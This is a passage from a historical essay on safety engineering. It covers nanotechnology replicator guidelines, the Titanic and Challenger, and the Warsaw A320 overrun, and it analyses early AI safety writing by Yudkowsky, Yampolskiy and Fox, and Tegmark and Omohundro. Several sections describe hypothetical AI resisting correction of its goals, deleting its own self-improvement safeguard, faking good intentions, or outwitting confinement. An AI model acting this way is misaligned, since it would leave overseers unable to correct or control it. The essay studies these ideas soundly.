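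Freitas and Merkle trace part of the idea to an observation in a 1980 NASA study that people on Earth could direct a self-copying factory on the Moon. They credit Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) with first describing broadcast instructions for nanotechnology. They also point out that a cell's nucleus similarly sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The idea also appealed for reasons besides safety, since a constructor without a memory is smaller and simpler, and its operators can quickly switch it to a new product.

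A press designed on this principle would have a ram with no power supply of its own, so cutting the external supply would stop it whatever else had gone wrong. But the principle also creates a new common cause of failure, because a mistaken instruction, or one from an intruder, reaches every constructor at once.

A second safeguard, the "vitamin architecture", makes a machine depend on some substance that does not exist in nature. Drexler compared this to a car in a 1990 afterword. A car needs petrol, oil and brake fluid, and no accident would make it able to run on tree sap. He had come to think that deliberate abuse was the greater danger.

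Freitas and Merkle called a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevented it from surviving mutation, evolving, competing with living things for resources, or using them as raw material. They wanted national and international law to prohibit any replicator that failed this test. They also listed 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, regarded each as a place where a designer could add a control.

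Robert Freitas had also asked what would happen if every safeguard failed. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), he estimated that machines feeding on living matter would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they converted, nearly all of which would become heat. That heat would make fast replicators detectable. A population slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to finish. Freitas concluded that, in all the scenarios he examined, watchful authorities could detect the outbreak in time to respond. His argument assumes that someone is watching with countermeasures ready, but not that the machines behave as designed.

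### The Foresight guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, where twelve people met to turn such ideas into rules. The participants included Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein, Christine Peterson and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor. The group revised its draft over the following year. Bill Joy, whose *Wired* article had just alarmed the public, accepted an invitation to discuss the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

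Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* followed in June. Its central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters listed ways to achieve this:

- dependence on a single artificial fuel or "vitamin";
- dependence on broadcast signals for copying, and sometimes for operating at all;
- control signals routed through the whole device, so that no part works by itself;
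- a programmed termination date.

They also asked for audit trails, and for encryption of any blueprint that a replicator carried. The encryption was meant to prevent replicators from evolving. If a machine stores its plans unencrypted, a copying error may change one instruction and leave the rest intact, and the altered machine may still work and pass the change on. If the plans are suitably encrypted, the same error scrambles them when the machine decodes them. The machine then cannot reproduce, so natural selection cannot act on the change.

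The drafters took as their precedent the guidelines on recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had issued in the 1970s. Private laboratories had voluntarily kept submitting their experiments for review, and the drafters hoped nanotechnologists would regulate themselves as willingly. Developers that certified their own compliance might get cheaper insurance. Laboratory certification and surprise inspections were possibilities for later versions.

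Version 4, in October 2004, replaced the list of principles with three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users gave themselves between 0 and 5 for each item, and the maximum total was 40 for professionals and companies and 55 for governments. The Foresight Institute explained that precise scoring was not yet necessary. A developer could score full marks without persuading anyone else, whereas a safety case has to satisfy an authority that can reject it. An insurer with its own money at stake might still have checked the answers, and the government scorecard included a call for access by outside inspectors.

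The engineering changed more than the enforcement did. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that self-copying assemblers were unnecessary because factories could use fixed nanoscale tools to make small parts and join them into larger ones. They said a tool taken out of such a factory would be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Drexler considered this approach simpler, more efficient and more obviously safe. Version 4 therefore told designers not to use self-replicating machines, and to confine any exceptions to approved and controlled circumstances. The nanotechnologists had arrived at the first of the York steps, which is to remove the dangerous component from the design. Ray Kurzweil (2006) endorsed the broadcast architecture but argued that manufacturing without self-replicating machines still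 had self-replication hidden within the system.

There is no sign that a safety engineer helped with any of this. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) lists the twelve original participants and more than a dozen later reviewers, none of whom was among the engineers Harper credited in the York debate. Jacobstein did not give most people's professions, so the list could include someone with relevant training, but in his *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* he described the drafters as "molecular nanotechnologists". Contact with conventional standards bodies came later. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* records that from July 2005 the institute belonged to the American group advising an international committee on nanotechnology standards. That committee had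 a working group on health, safety and the environment, but Foresight's representative, David Forrest, first joined the one on measurement.

The guidelines had some influence. Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where Merkle and Freitas worked, endorsed them in June 2000, and its president wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them. A General Dynamics study for NASA, which found self-replicating machines feasible, also evaluated adherence to the guidelines, according to the Foresight Institute. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of standards for self-replicating machines, in wording based partly on the guidelines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Freeman Dyson, the physicist, thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but easy to relax later.

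Jacobstein thought that layers of embedded controls could make a replicator as safe as its designers wished, but that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most of them. Protecting against such an adversary might require an "immune system" of defensive machines, and he acknowledged that attackers could subvert that too.

### Whether such machines were possible

In 2003 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were studying nanotechnology for the British government. Many participants at their workshop that year thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some were more concerned about nanotubes and other tiny particles, which might harm health in unpredictable ways. In their final report, in July 2004, the two academies similarly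 said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry.

Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* explained the scepticism by noting that drawings of nanoscale submarines and robots are based on the assumption that engineers can shrink familiar machinery, but physics looks very different at that scale. This objection applies to Drexler's designs more than to replicators in general, since bacteria copy themselves.

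But two computer scientists had told the same study that making Drexler's assemblers dependable would take a good deal of new science. Robin Milner, famous for his mathematical theories of interacting programs, and Susan Stepney, of the University of York, wrote *Nanotechnology* (2003) on behalf of the UK Computing Research Committee. They found no conclusive argument against the assemblers. The new science would include theories of how behaviour emerges from vast numbers of interacting machines and how structures grow. Designers would have to make the machines safe and show by analysis that they had done so, and Milner and Stepney expected both tasks to make "unprecedented demands".

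They also thought the machines would inevitably evolve. Each machine would contain so few atoms that a manufacturing fault or a cosmic ray could change its behavior by altering a single atom. Among enough machines, some would mutate, and a population that varies and reproduces will undergo selection. The Foresight drafters believed they could prevent such evolution.

Milner and Stepney did not mention the guidelines, and their argument does not refute them. Evolution needs changes that pass to the next generation. A damaged machine with an intact blueprint may still build normal copies, and encryption is meant to make a damaged blueprint useless. But encryption protects only the blueprint, so the safeguard might fail if the part that reads or checks the blueprint is damaged. Nobody could measure how often that would happen without a working replicator, and none existed. As late as 2023 the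 Foresight Institute (2023) was holding a workshop to shortlist possible architectures for programmable molecular tools, so the safeguards remained untested on the machines they were meant for.

### The Titanic exchange

On 9 August 2001, Extropians subscriber Michael Butler asked whether the builders of new technology should be more like conventional engineers. His post, *Chills down my spine* (Butler, 2001), quoted a passage from Roy Brander's lecture on the *Titanic* and risk management. The passage described the ship's 32 engineering staff, who kept the lights and pumps running until the hull broke in half. All of them died, as did the nine men the shipyard had sent to help with the maiden voyage. Butler wondered how many "engineers" in Silicon Valley would meet that challenge.

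He then said that software engineers "aren't BSEs", presumably meaning they lacked an engineering degree, and asked whether they should be, and when. He ended by asking, "How about nanotechnology engineers?"

Yudkowsky replied 65 minutes later. He was interested in Brander's history of ship design, in which early iron ships had several layers of protection and later ones gradually lost them. He did not say whether anyone should need a qualification.

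The letters after Brander's name in *The RMS Titanic and its Times*, an earlier version of the lecture, indicate that he was a professional engineer. The *NDIA lecture* that Butler had read mainly compared the *Titanic* with the *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. Brunel gave it a double hull and about fifty watertight compartments, with walls that rose 30 feet above the waterline. In 1862 a rock tore a hole 83 feet long and 9 feet wide in the outer hull, but the inner hull stayed dry and the ship reached port with a slight list. The iceberg opened only about 12 square feet of the *Titanic*'s hull, roughly a sixtieth as much, but the damage stretched across more compartments than the ship could survive losing. The *Titanic*'s compartment walls ended about 10 feet above the waterline, so as the bow sank, water spilled over the top of each wall in turn into the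 next compartment.

Double hulls were expensive and high walls inconvenienced passengers, so most later shipowners had done without them. Brander thought that engineers who introduced a profitable new technology could, for a while, get the safety features they wanted. Once every shipping line had the technology, competition led owners to cut those features.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to follow this pattern. The first nanotechnology would have all the safety features that Foresight suggested, and they would work, but standards would slip as the technology spread and small savings began to matter. He would have expected the same of Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals, "if not for the Singularity factor". He was tempted to compare *Creating Friendly AI*, his recent design document, with the *Great Eastern*. He expected the Singularity to follow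 at once, leaving no time for anyone to build a *Titanic* fifty years later.

Butler asked about the people who would build a system. Yudkowsky assumed that the first builders would succeed and worried about later ones, though for AI he thought there would be no later builders to worry about. Neither man raised the York engineers' question of how to show that a system was safe.

Brander's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In the early 1850s, before the *Great Eastern* sailed, the American shipowner Edward Collins was winning passengers from the cautious Cunard line by running his ships at reckless speed. One ship, the *Arctic*, collided with another vessel in fog in 1854, and only 52 of the 330 people aboard survived. So a new technology does not always begin with a careful builder who has money to spare. Brunel could add his safety features because his investors trusted him almost completely.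 He was also protecting the ship against flooding, a danger sailors had always known. The builders of a first superhuman AI would have no such experience of how it might fail.

Brander also described a kind of erosion that competition alone does not explain. He drew on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. On an earlier flight, gas had passed the joint's first rubber seal and begun to eat into the backup seal. Engineers recorded the damage, noted that more than two-thirds of the backup was left, and closed the report. Vaughan called this process, in which each departure from the standard becomes the new standard, the normalisation of deviance. A team working on a single decisive AI project could come to accept deviations in its own test results in the same way, before the AI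 was in use.

### Yudkowsky's earlier change of mind

In the Titanic exchange, Yudkowsky sounded fairly relaxed about the first nanotechnology, but some years earlier he had stopped believing that the technology would be easy to manage. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the change to 1997 or 1998.

Yudkowsky recalled growing up on books that defended technology against people who wanted to regulate it "into oblivion". When someone remarked that a technology had risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of wanting applause or wanting to stop the technology. Then he got into a debate about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Other enthusiasts expected defence to be easy, and some talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945.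 He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they could observe and control every bit.

By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He worried about attackers, whereas fuel dependence and broadcast control mainly prevent accidents. So in 2001 he could, without contradiction, expect Foresight's safeguards to work and still think nanotechnology extremely dangerous.

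Yudkowsky wrote this recollection ten years later, in an essay about his own mistakes, and he was hard on his younger self. He wrote that he had responded to the new danger by changing as few of his existing opinions as possible. He was already planning to build AI, and he decided that people should develop it as fast as they could, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He did not conclude that powerful technologies in general needed more caution.

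## Futurists who called for a new discipline for advanced AI

By June 2001, Yudkowsky had a detailed plan for the AI he wanted to build as soon as possible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he argued that engineers could not make it safe by adding safeguards to a finished design. They would have to design its goals so that it would seek their corrections, and keep seeking them as it rewrote its own program. No existing branch of engineering taught how to do this, and in 2012 two other writers called for a new science that would.

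In the document, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who hoped to bind AIs with unbreakable rules, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He was not replying to safety engineers, and he took his list of common questions from mailing lists.

### A goal system that accepts correction

An engineer can replace a faulty program in a factory press, and the press does nothing to prevent this. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine that pursues goals might have a reason to resist. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake. Its future self will work towards all three goals if it blocks the change, but only two if it allows it. The AI judges these futures by its present goals, so it blocks the change, even if it doesn't resent its programmers or fear for its own survival.

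His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. The AI would treat each goal as a guess about something outside itself, which the programmers knew more about. He called this "external reference semantics". A programmer's objection to a goal would then give the AI evidence about what it had been trying to achieve all along.

In his numerical example, an AI thinks that some action is 90% likely to be Friendly. It also believes that programmers object to 90% of unFriendly actions but wrongly object to only one Friendly action in 10,000. A programmer now objects. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action is unFriendly becomes

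(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

One sentence from a programmer has overturned the AI's earlier opinion. But the result depends on the AI's high estimate of its programmers, which the programmers themselves would have typed in. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular and thought some circularity might be unavoidable.

He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If the programmers' words simply raise or lower the strength of a goal, the AI may start to value the words themselves. In one of his imaginary dialogues, an AI learns that its programmer is dissatisfied with its goals and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. In a later version, after more work on the design, the AI stops to ask what the programmer meant, because a few seconds' delay does much less harm than a disastrous mistake.

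Self-modification made the problem harder. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to keep a feature of its program only if it could see a good reason for it, so it would eventually remove an unexplained prohibition. He thought the AI should therefore treat even its own source code as evidence of what the programmers had thought was right. It could then conclude that they had made a mistake in a particular goal or even in the design of the goal system. He considered programmer error nearly certain and wanted an architecture that could recover from it.

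For this reason he wrote little in the document about which values an AI should have. He thought that an AI with a good enough structure might learn them from someone who answered its questions by gut instinct, although he did not recommend trying this. The Singularity Institute had not begun to program its AI, so nobody could test whether a system built this way would accept correction.

### The safeguards Yudkowsky borrowed

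Yudkowsky did take some ideas from engineering. He noted that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. By the same reasoning, he wanted Friendliness to survive faulty hardware, programming errors and stray radiation, even if he expected computers to be reliable.

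He also proposed a "flight recorder", which would log every input to the AI with exact timing. If the hardware was deterministic, investigators could later reconstruct the AI's state at any moment and search for the point at which it had decided to hide something. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its existence. An alternative that needed less computing was to write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI could not alter.

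Yudkowsky's third device, for "controlled ascent", counts the improvements an AI makes to itself. If the AI normally makes 1,000 a day, it should stop improving itself and call its programmers when 50,000 have built up without their approval. At 51,000 it should save its state and shut down. The program checks the counter after every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky wanted this device in every self-improving system, however primitive, but called it a makeshift. For instance, it would not catch an AI that made only a few very good improvements.

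The counter resembles the interlock on a press, except that the interlock is separate hardware and the counter is part of a program the AI may learn to rewrite. An AI might even delete it innocently, taking it for a bug. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain level of ability, safeguards would work only with the AI's agreement. He thought a Friendly AI would agree, because anyone who honestly assessed a new and untested AI would recommend precautions. He had little hope for safeguards against an AI that had turned hostile: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

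An engineer on the York list would have found this arrangement odd, because an interlock is meant to work when the controller has failed. Yudkowsky would have to reply that no separate device could contain a machine far more capable than its makers. If that is wrong, independent safeguards are still worth having. He favoured some himself, including the storage the AI could not alter.

Yudkowsky disagreed with the engineers more completely over certification. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanotechnology developer has followed the Foresight guidelines and encrypted a replicator's blueprint. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would produce code that only looked well organised. He preferred informal pressure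 from people free to judge each project for themselves. He also trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that they would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

Another part of the same document weakens that last argument. Yudkowsky expected that more powerful computers would reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI, but not the intelligence needed to make it Friendly. Eventually a mediocre team with enough hardware could build one first. He saw this danger and hoped that a workable theory would have spread through the whole field by then. But his plan gave nobody the power a certifier has to refuse a team that has not understood the theory.

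### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Within three years, Yudkowsky replaced the plan's account of what Friendliness is with a new one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). The title refers to what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. On his homepage, he later told readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes *Creating Friendly AI*, but he didn't specify there which of its claims were wrong. An admirer, writing in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, regretted that Yudkowsky had condemned or deleted so much, and thought that readers needed the 2001 document to understand its successor.

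Yudkowsky's best-known change of mind was a separate one, about AI proposals he made in 1997, before he had a theory of Friendly AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realising in late 2002 what those proposals would really have done.

He also changed his view of proof, without marking it as a retraction. In 2001 he had written that any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation was "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". By the end of 2008 he wanted strong guarantees. *What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay from the debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), describes an AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row without losing the guarantee that its values stayed the same. A reader of the 2001 document would not have expected proof to become the aim, but the two statements don't quite contradict each other, since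 engineers might prove that a machine keeps its goals without proving that all its thinking is correct.

### Yampolskiy and Fox's argument

The fullest case for a new discipline came in 2012 from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. They began *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* by rejecting machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally. They complained that most of its papers were only about which school of ethics to program, and covered only machines of human intelligence or below. They argued that people do not agree on one moral code, and that nobody could choose one for everyone. A machine that correctly predicted people's moral judgements would not be enough either, because a swindler can do the same, and a machine that knows what people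 consider right may have no motive to do it.

Their next premise was that intelligence does not guarantee good motives. They cited AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which works with any reward its designer specifies. Goals that favour human welfare are a tiny part of all possible goals. This shows that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, but gives little indication of how likely that is, because engineers do not pick goals at random.

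Yampolskiy and Fox then argued that such a machine would not outgrow its goals. They borrowed an example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill some. A machine would protect its goals for the same reason, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI with three goals. It would also need matter and energy, which people need too, and it would get them if it was much more powerful than people. This could end in human extinction even if the machine's makers had not given it any hatred of humanity.

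The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people need not care much what robots want, as long as the robots obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox agreed that law and trade might be enough while machines stayed close to human ability, but they did not expect this to last, because a machine more powerful than the state would have no reason to fear punishment and would need nothing that people could offer it. They thought rules written into the machine would also fail, since it could find loopholes or meet situations that the people who wrote them had never imagined.

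Yampolskiy and Fox were slightly more hopeful about confinement. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist could ask a confined AI which to try first. The answer is a single choice, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would waste three years at most. They thought such "safe questions" were useful as a stopgap, but expected a superintelligence to outwit its guards.

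The remaining option was to give the machine the right goals from the start and make sure it kept them, which was the centre of their "new science of safety engineering". For machines designed from scratch, its practitioners would define goals that help humanity and preserve them through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. For machines modelled on the brain, they would try to keep human values from being corrupted. The futurists wanted decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, "among other specialists", to do this work. Although they called it safety engineering, they took little from that field's methods and did not discuss hazard analysis or safety cases.

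They wanted expert boards, modelled on those that review medical research, to examine AI projects in advance and have the power to restrict or ban those that might lead to AGI. On this point they were closer to the engineers than Yudkowsky had been in 2001.

Most of these premises depend on the machine becoming far more capable than people, which Yampolskiy and Fox expected soon after it reached human level. If the machine doesn't become that capable, their concession about law and trade applies, and ordinary methods are much more useful.

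### Why they wanted proof

Yampolskiy and Fox asked that every generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade to it are safe. This follows from their argument that tests cover only the situations testers think of, and that a clever machine could fake good intentions. A simple program can check a proof line by line, even if the machine that wrote it is dishonest.

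They acknowledged that nobody knew how to do this. One difficulty was a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P has a proof in the system T". The theorem states that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

Suppose T could prove that whatever it proves is true. It would then prove □P → P for every statement P, including "0 = 1". By the theorem, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true.

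This is a problem for a machine that is designing its successor. The successor will take any action it can prove safe, so before switching it on, the machine needs assurance that actions proved safe really are safe. The theorem rules out this assurance if both machines reason in the same system. The machine could use a stronger system than its successor, but then each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last. Researchers might find a way round this, and Yampolskiy and Fox mentioned tentative efforts. They also feared that a single ordinary bug could void the whole guarantee.

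A more basic objection is that, even if logicians solved all this, a proof would cover only the specification, as with the factory press. The specification may describe the world wrongly or leave out something people value. Harper had made much the same point to the York list in 2000.

The objection applies especially to Yampolskiy and Fox. They wanted "mathematical certainty", if possible, that people would endorse a machine's moral judgements, but they had also described human values as a complex and inconsistent mixture. Nobody can prove that a program conforms to such a mixture until someone has stated it precisely, and people would disagree about how to state it.

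In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed guaranteeing the standard by which an AI chooses its actions, but not their consequences, so that nobody has to model the whole world to prove something useful. However, an AI could preserve a bad standard perfectly for a billion generations. He hoped to avoid this by having the AI work out what people would want, rather than follow a list of things its programmers favoured. This approach depends on whether the programmers can define "what people would want" correctly.

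### Provably safe machines

The demand for proof returned on a larger scale once AI could write programs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called proof the only path to an AGI that people could be sure of controlling. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Yampolskiy and Fox had relied on Steve Omohundro's earlier work on self-improving machines. Tegmark and Omohundro started from the fact that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

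People could therefore let an untrusted AI write software, as long as the software came with a proof that it met its specification. The computer scientist George Necula had introduced such "proof-carrying code" in 1998. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of only about 300 lines can check proofs written in one established proof language. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that people write the specification with an AI's help but never let the AI write the checker. Chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would have hardware that prevented them from operating without a valid proof. They thought neural networks were too messy to verify, so the software would generally not be one. Other AI tools would extract what a trained network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

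Ken Frith had asked how to assure a system that keeps changing itself. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, each new version must come with its own proof before it runs, so nobody has to start counting failure-free hours again. For anything a specification can state, this is a better answer than the one Frith received. Tegmark and Omohundro were not responding to him, but they recommended a book by Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers in the York debate, for its approach to designing safety into whole systems.

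Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is most convincing for properties of computers, because an engineer can precisely state a requirement such as that nobody may gain access without valid credentials. People had already built and verified seL4, the core of an operating system, though Tegmark and Omohundro noted that this took enormous effort. They hoped AI would make such work routine.

They also wanted much more than this. In one of their examples, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, but the plan stops them because a biochemical AI will not release a design unless the design is proven safe for humans. A specification of "safe for humans" would have to describe how any possible molecule affects a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about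 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and the modeller would also need to know that particular body's starting condition.

The Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing illustrates what formal checks normally cover. Before the landing, engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing system's computer design against every permitted input. This ruled out certain design errors, but gave no assurance about the physical descent or a short circuit in the computer. A buyer of a "provably safe" DNA synthesiser would also have to worry about whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Someone would have to inspect the machine regularly to confirm that it does.

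Even inside a computer network, it is harder to prove that a program is harmless to others than to prove that it is secure. A programmer can prove that a server will resist a stated class of attacks. But to prove that a program will never damage anyone else's server, the programmer would need to know every flaw in every server it might contact, including undiscovered ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro still argued on logical grounds that proof was necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This argument is sound for a property of the computer as its designers describe it, since in principle they could check every state. It doesn't show that one could prove a drone will never hurt anyone, because the people below the drone are not part of its computer's state.

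They compared their scheme to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to government experts that a drug is safe. But regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence and sometimes mislead. The comparison supports giving an authority the power to refuse permission, as in aviation, more than it supports requiring mathematical proof.

They did recognise some of these gaps. Their list of unsolved problems included sensors that an attacker cannot fool, hardware that detects tampering, and proofs that the probability of an undesirable outcome stays below a stated limit. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world that allows for uncertainty, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The framework makes explicit that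 the guarantee holds only relative to the model, so engineers can argue about whether the model is good enough, as they do with the models behind a bridge or an autopilot.

Finding proofs, part of what they had called hard, is becoming easier to automate. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. AI provers have kept improving rapidly since. This progress does little to answer the objection, because the theorems in such a library concern purely mathematical objects, whose definitions do not have to match anything in a laboratory or on a road. Easier proving should help indirectly, because engineers can derive the consequences of a draft specification, revise it when they notice one they don't want, and prove everything again. But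 they would still have to recognise the unwanted consequence, and for a phrase like "safe for humans" that takes knowledge of biology and a decision about how much risk to accept.

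## Whether the environment can be bounded

A proof about a DNA synthesiser, a stability theorem for a robot and a test record for an airliner all depend on assumptions about the world outside the machine. Engineers usually assume that the environment is bounded, meaning that its disturbances stay within limits known at design time. If a gust or a flooded runway exceeds those limits, a machine can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. In 2000 Harper told the York list that aviation's best-known safety target rested on an unstated assumption about who deals with the environment, and that this assumption might no longer hold once software chose an aircraft's actions.

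### The pilot behind the target

The target allows each catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flying hours. European regulators derived it by allowing an aircraft's systems one serious accident per ten million hours, a tenth of the existing total, and dividing that allowance among 100 possible failures. In the Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, the guidance that Harper was criticising, they said they had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily", because a manufacturer cannot tell whether a new aircraft meets the overall limit until it has analysed every system on board. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each could meet the target and their combined rate could still be ten times the allowance.

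If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each could meet the target and the total would still be ten times the allowance.

Harper was more interested in the accidents that the regulators had left out of the calculation. These were about nine in ten of all accidents, and they came from human error, severe weather and other causes outside the aircraft's systems. In the older aircraft that the argument was based on, the systems carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and the pilot dealt with the outside world. A command that failed to arrive therefore counted as a system failure, and a wrong command counted as human error. Automatic systems that generate their own commands can also give the wrong one, but the calculation doesn't account for that.

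If software replaced the pilots and performed exactly as well as they had, the aircraft would still have one accident per million hours, but many of the accidents once blamed on pilots would now count as system failures. The aircraft could then exceed its allowance for system failures almost tenfold without being any more dangerous. The regulator would have to relax the target or demand more of the software than anyone had demanded of pilots, and the accident record does not show which is right.

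In a later reissue of the guidance, the regulators told manufacturers to judge each failure together with adverse conditions such as gusts, icing or a bad runway. They also wanted analysts to consider what a system might do "in its normal response to unusual or abnormal external factors", which comes close to Harper's worry. But they defined a failure as a loss of function or a malfunction, and a system that responds normally has suffered neither, so it is unclear how the one-in-a-billion figure would apply to it.

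### The overrun at Warsaw

Harper's example was a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm on 14 September 1993 and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. Harper thought the accident had happened even though the braking system had made the right decision. He wrote his summary partly from memory and invited corrections, and it contains several errors.

The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), which Peter Ladkin transcribed and put online. The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. The tower's outdated wind data indicated a light headwind, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots,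 above the limit of 10. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels touched down firmly nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from its engines, and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift. Spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in flight, so a computer kept them locked until it detected a landing. Reverse thrust was available only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which required a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. The spoilers opened under the same condition, or if the main wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots could not override the lock, so when they called for reverse thrust, they got none until the left leg was down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment that the published airport information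 did not mention.

Harper argued that the computer was right to wait. If the brakes had gripped on one side only, the aircraft might have veered off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end. The pilots could also have taken off again and retried the landing. He concluded that there was "no flaw in the system design" and blamed the accident mainly on air traffic control, for misinforming the pilots about the wind.

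The Main Commission instead blamed the crew's decisions. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. But the commission also said that design features had affected what the crew could do, and it asked Airbus to study an emergency override. Harper was also wrong about the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, not the weight on the wheels. The tyres were sliding on a film of water on the flooded runway.

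The best test of Harper's "no flaw" claim comes from Clive Leyman who, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace. Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) estimated that when the nosewheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the computer required 12.6 on the two main legs together. The aircraft was going too fast to meet that threshold, however evenly the pilots had landed. Leyman calculated that a level landing would still have cut the delay from nine seconds to about four.

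Leyman then changed one factor at a time. Under the actual conditions, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830. If the brakes and spoilers had worked without delay, it would have stopped in about 2,745 metres. The rule used on Airbus's larger A330 and A340, which required only one main leg and the nosewheel to be on the ground, would have achieved this. But the aircraft would also have stopped in time if the pilots had limited their extra speed to 20 knots, or if the tyres had not been sliding on water. He therefore counted the crew, the design and the conditions as causes, and saw no benefit in singling one out.

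Leyman's most useful finding is that Lufthansa allowed approaches at almost the highest speed the designers had assumed. The computer's rule worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots for wind shear, which left a margin of eight. Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left three, and Leyman thought that too little for gusty weather. At Warsaw the aircraft was 29 knots above normal as it came over the runway.

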